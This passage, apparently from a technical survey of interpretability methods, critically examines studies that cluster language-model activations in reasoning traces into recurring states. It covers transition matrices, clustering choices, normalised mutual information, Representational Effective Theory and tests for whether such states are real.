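Cluster membership can therefore replace the full activation map only for information that differs between clusters. In these small MFAs, a sequence of region labels could show a change from one continent to another but not a change in the position of the correct answer. Using more, smaller regions could recover some of that information, but the reconstruction results suggest that this is inefficient, because ten local coordinates improved reconstruction as much as a 32-fold increase in the number of clusters.

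## Reasoning traces: sequences of recurring states

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens, long enough to ask whether a model moves through a few recurring phases, such as setting up a problem, calculating and checking. Researchers turn the text into a sequence of states as follows:

1. Cut the text into units, such as numbered steps, sentences or single tokens.
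2. Summarise the activation maps in each unit as one vector.
3. Cluster the vectors, so that each unit gets a label.
4. Count how often each label follows each of the others.

Suppose the labels are A, A, B, A, B, C. A leads to A once and to B twice, so the estimated probability of staying in A is 1/3 and of moving to B is 2/3. These estimates form the transition matrix of a Markov chain. Unlike the experiments with known state machines, reasoning traces have no true matrix to compare the estimates with, so they have to be checked another way.

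### Clusters that follow the order of the steps

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied this procedure to three small models answering mathematical, factual and commonsense questions. They split each response into steps at markers such as "Step 1:". They took the activation maps from the last layer, reduced each to a vector x of 128 numbers, and summed xxᵀ over the tokens in each step, which gives the same kind of matrix as in diametrical clustering. They then added the matrices of all earlier steps and kept the 64 largest eigenvalues of the total. Finally, they used k-means to group these lists into five clusters. The paper gives no reason for choosing five.

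Yu and colleagues read the steps in each cluster and gave it a name, such as "problem framing" or "answer synthesis". They found that some clusters mostly begin a response, while others appear at the end and are rarely followed by a different cluster. They also used the transition matrix to simulate ten-step sequences. The clusters came in the same average order in the simulated and real sequences for seven of the nine combinations of model and data set. For the other two, the rank correlation between the simulated and real orders was 0.70.

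However, the way the summaries are computed largely produces this order. Adding xxᵀ cannot lower an eigenvalue, so all 64 numbers stay the same or grow with every step. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the total squared length of the tokens so far. If every token has a squared length of 1 and every step has 30 tokens, the sum rises by 30 at each step. K-means could recover the step number from these totals whatever the text was about.

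The reported positions fit this explanation. For Llama on questions about social situations, the five clusters have average positions of 1.2, 2.0, 3.0, 3.6 and 3.9. The paper's caption labels these as simulated, but they are probably the real positions. In the other set of figures, the last cluster's average position is between 6.35 and 6.56 for all nine combinations, as expected if a ten-step simulation entered that cluster around the third step and stayed there. Llama's clusters are in the same order in both sets.

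The growing totals also make it hard for a state to recur within a response. If one template is larger than another in every entry, a response that has become closer to the larger one can never become closer to the smaller one again. If a model reread the question at step six, that step would therefore get a label typical of late steps, not the label of the first reading.

The eigenvalues also discard sign and direction. A first step with the maps (3, 0) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 9 and 1, as does one with the maps (0, −3) and (1, 0). The clusters group steps by how strong and how spread out the activations are, not by which pattern is present, so they aren't states in the sense of recurring templates.

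The cluster names add little support for the order. Yu and colleagues describe a typical path from scenario description through option evaluation to answer synthesis, but their own table ranks answer synthesis third, scenario description fourth and detailed option evaluation last. The simulation is also a weak check because the transition matrix came from the same responses. A better check would shuffle the steps within each response before adding up the matrices. If the clusters still came in a clear order, adding up the matrices would have produced it.

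Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, reused these clusters with K = 7. For each step, they used centred kernel alignment to measure how much the similarities between its tokens change from one layer to the next, and called the total "reasoning energy". The energy differed between clusters, and responses with wrong answers tended to have less of it in certain clusters, especially late ones. If the clusters mainly reflect how far a response has progressed, these energy differences are differences between early and late steps. Wei and colleagues reject comparing eigenvalues between layers as "geometrically meaningless" unless the eigenvectors are aligned. The same objection applies to their clustering, which compares eigenvalues between responses whose eigenvectors may differ just as much.

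### Most sentences lie outside dense groups

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid described in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning before each move. The researchers split this reasoning into 153,622 sentences and averaged the activation maps at layer 15 over each sentence, instead of using the cumulative summaries. They reduced the averages to 100 principal components, which kept 78% of the variance, scaled each resulting vector to length one, and ran k-means with K = 12.

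Okcu and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, the density-based method used on ALBERT, which keeps groups that persist over a wide range of density thresholds and labels everything else as noise. It labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise. They preferred k-means because it gives every sentence a cluster label and scored better on the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them. But k-means minimises the variance within clusters, so for a given K it scores well on this index almost automatically.

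The HDBSCAN result is hard to reconcile with a model that is always in one of a few discrete states, because most sentences should then lie in dense groups. K-means hides this problem because it assigns every sentence to a cluster, including those that lie between groups. Still, the HDBSCAN result doesn't rule out discrete states. Density is hard to estimate in 100 dimensions, and the result depends on the minimum cluster size the analyst sets. If a sentence changes phase halfway through, averaging can also place it between two real groups. One could test the method on artificial data with 12 known clusters and a realistic amount of overlap, and count how many points HDBSCAN labels as noise.

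Okcu and colleagues compared the k-means clusters with labels for what each sentence does, such as reading the grid or working out a move. They used normalised mutual information (NMI). The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing an item's label in one set reduces the entropy H, or uncertainty, of its label in the other. A common form of the measure is

NMI = 2I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B)).

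It is 0 if the two sets of labels are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the clusters and sentence labels, it was 0.131.

For example, with four equally common labels and 12 equally common clusters, the entropies would be 2 bits and about 3.6 bits. Even if every cluster contained sentences with only one label, NMI would be 0.72, because three clusters would share each label. An NMI of 0.131 would correspond to 0.37 bits of mutual information, so knowing a sentence's cluster would remove about 18% of the uncertainty about its label.

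Errors in the labels, which gpt-oss-20b produced, lower the NMI somewhat. When compared with 152 sentences labelled by people, 91% of the model's "conclusion" labels were correct, but only 32% of its labels for checking its own work were. A low NMI means that we can't read the clusters as "calculating" or "checking", and Okcu and colleagues refer to them by number. The clusters could still be sharply separated by something else, such as sentence format.

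The clusters carry some information about the model's decisions. Okcu and colleagues forced the model to pick a move at many points in each trace and defined commitment as the point after which its choice no longer changed. Commitment typically came about halfway through. One cluster, C10, contained 14.0% of the sentences at commitment, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matched positions in the same traces. Matching the positions rules out the explanation that the clusters only track position, which is a weakness of Yu and colleagues' results. Four clusters, including C10, were also 1.3 to 1.65 times as common as expected when the preferred move changed, whether the new move was better or worse.

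However, 86% of commitment sentences fell in other clusters, so C10 is not a "commitment state". These results could also occur without discrete states. If the activations varied smoothly as a decision formed, dividing them into 12 clusters would still produce some that were more common near commitment.

### A summary trained to predict itself

In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) looked for states in a learned summary of the activations. The name Representational Effective Theory (RET) comes from physics, where an effective theory might describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of its individual molecules.

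RET trains two small networks. An encoder compresses a middle layer's activation maps for all the tokens so far into a vector z of 128 numbers. A predictor then estimates the next token's z from the current z alone. Training reduces the gap between this estimate and the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The slow copy helps prevent the encoder from always producing the same vector, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

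Ustaomeroglu and Qu applied this to gpt-oss-20b solving maths problems. They centred the summaries over samples, scaled them to length one and ran k-means with K = 64, then merged clusters with similar templates into 12 groups. Another language model named the groups from sample passages. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b set up an inequality and began a long stretch of algebra. It interrupted the algebra several times with remarks such as "Wait, we already added 6" and returned to it each time, so these labels can recur within a response.

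The table shows, for 64 clusters, how often the label changed from one token to the next. The last column gives the share of the variance in the next summary that the current summary predicts.

| Representation | Average run (tokens) | Switches per 100 tokens | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.33 | 75.5 | 0.62 |
| Principal components | 1.31 | 76.9 | 0.72 |
| SAE features | 1.36 | 73.5 | 0.49 |
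| Temporal SAE features | 3.07 | 36.0 | 0.61 |
| RET, current token only | 3.24 | 31.9 | 0.88 |
| RET | 4.05 | 26.3 | 0.91 |

With the 12 merged groups, runs in RET averaged 11.7 tokens. Cluster assignments based on raw activations, principal components and SAE features changed on about three tokens out of four.

### Does the training create the stability?

A summary can be predictable just because it changes slowly. For example, if each new summary is 95% of the previous summary plus 5% of a new, independent random vector, the current summary predicts about 90% of the variance in the next, almost the same as for RET. The summaries' cluster labels would also change much less often than those of the random vectors, even though the series has no phases. RET's encoder could learn to smooth in this way because it receives all earlier tokens.

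The best evidence against this explanation is the version of RET that sees only the current token. It can't average over tokens, yet it reduced switching relative to raw activations by almost nine tenths as much as full RET did. The activations must therefore already contain slowly changing information, which is plausible because attention has brought in information from earlier text.

Each activation map has 2,880 entries, some reflecting the current word and others the wider context, and RET is still trained to keep whatever helps to predict the next summary. Such a preference can strongly affect the result. The temporal SAE, which is trained to give neighbouring tokens similar values, produced clusters that switched about half as often as those of an ordinary SAE. Long runs of one state are therefore evidence that the activations contain slowly changing information and that the method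 selected it, but not that the network as a whole moves through stable phases, since the same activations also contain the rapid changes that RET discards.

Testing whether the summaries change at the right places is more informative, because the training doesn't specify where those are. Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave a smaller model, Pythia-160M, stories with abrupt changes of scene, such as from a football goal to a rainstorm. Average cosine similarity was higher within scenes than between them by 0.64 for RET, 0.08 for raw activations and 0.24 for a running average over four tokens. The running average changed more smoothly than RET but blurred the boundaries, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the result. However, an average over more tokens would be a fairer comparison for scenes much longer than four tokens.

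For the maths traces, language models rated how well a description based only on the sequence of labels matched a description based on the text. RET scored 5.74 out of 10, the better of two versions of the temporal SAE scored 4.86, and the ordinary SAE scored 3.52. RET's labels gave it an advantage because they were full descriptions, while each SAE feature had only a list of five tokens. Most solutions also go from set-up through calculation to an answer, so this common outline could raise the scores. Comparing each description with the text of a different problem would show by how much.

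The boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the clustering with identical settings, the new groups had an NMI of 0.637 with the old ones. Retraining the encoder lowered the NMI to between 0.53 and 0.56. They treat 0.637 as the ceiling when comparing other settings, which is reasonable, but well-separated states would have produced an NMI close to 1.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also pushed activations towards a cluster's template. Asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one by one, but it used a formula when pushed towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval". Pushing towards another cluster, C30, added at least three expressions of doubt, checking or backtracking in 23 of 33 prompts, compared with 10 and 16 for two kinds of SAE steering. The direction of a template can therefore affect how the model reasons. The cluster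 names are less reliable, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe C30 in the main text as a cluster for resolving ambiguity but call it "spatial configuration interpretation" in the appendix.

### Rules for choosing K

| Study | Unit | K | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Numbered step, with all earlier steps | 5 | No reason given |
| Wei and colleagues | The same | 7 | The same method with a larger K |
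| Okcu and colleagues | Sentence | 12 | Compared clustering methods, but gave no criterion for 12 |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Token | 64, merged into 12 | Specific names and readable traces |

None of these numbers is an estimate of how many states a model has, so two studies using 12 for the same model isn't evidence that it has 12 states. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried 32 and 128 clusters, and 8 and 16 groups. The results agreed with the original groups about as well as a repeat with identical settings did. Their findings therefore don't depend on one choice of K, but no choice stands out as correct.

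K matters more when the clusters feed into training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, cluster the steps of each response separately and link two clusters if one directly follows the other. They then train a model to produce reasoning whose links form a compact network, using the reward

C/2 + 1/(1 + L).

Here C measures how often a cluster's neighbours are linked to each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two clusters. If ten steps form ten clusters, the network is a chain with C = 0 and L of about 3.7, and the reward is 0.21. If the same steps form three clusters that all follow one another at some point, C, L and the reward are all 1.

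With one training algorithm, this reward raised Qwen3-4B's average on four maths tests from 64.5 to 72.2, slightly above the 71.7 reached by rewarding correct answers. The clusters come from a separate model that turns text into vectors, so they describe what Qwen wrote, not its activations. The improvement doesn't establish that the clusters are real reasoning functions. Training with steps assigned to clusters at random would show whether the grouping matters.

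A common rule of thumb sets the number of clusters, K, to about √M, where M is the number of steps. A response of 100 steps therefore gets ten clusters. The transition matrix then has 100 entries, but the response has only 99 transitions, or about one per entry. That may be enough to draw a network of links for a single response, but it is far too few to estimate transition probabilities.

Pooling responses doesn't help, because the rule raises K along with M. For Okcu and colleagues' 153,622 sentences, it would give 392 clusters and still only about one transition per entry, while their 12 clusters give more than 1,000 transitions per entry. Collecting four times as much text would also double K even if the model hadn't changed, so the rule sets a level of detail and doesn't estimate how many states there are.

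### Testing whether a state is more than a label

The analyst should first compare these results with results from artificial data built like the surrogate recordings in EEG research. For RET, this would require retraining the encoder on it, because the training itself favours stability. If the labels lasted just as long and the summaries were just as predictable on the artificial data, neither result would be evidence of phases.

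If the states are discrete, fewer activation maps should also fall near the midpoint between two neighbouring templates than in the artificial data, and a trace should cross that region quickly instead of drifting through it.

The order of the states should be tested separately. RET's 12 groups change on only 10.9 of every 100 tokens, so guessing that the next token stays in the same group is right about 89% of the time. A transition matrix can therefore predict well without capturing any order among the states. A harder test would be to remove the repeats and predict the next different state on new traces. These predictions should be more accurate than those based on position in the trace and those based on a few continuous coordinates of the activations.

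X's swap test on small transformers could be adapted to reasoning traces, but it should compare pairs of maps that are equally far apart, some within a cluster and some across a boundary. Two maps from the same cluster are usually closer together than two from different clusters, so swapping them would change the model's behaviour less even if the activations varied smoothly. If swaps across the boundary have a much larger effect than equally distant swaps within a cluster, the boundary is relevant to the model's behaviour.

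Such swaps also have to keep the written text the same, because the model's earlier text is part of its input. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to that decision's move and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another trace produced that trace's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Much of what carries over from one sentence to the next may therefore be in the text, and a cluster of activations could be stable because the words before it haven't changed.
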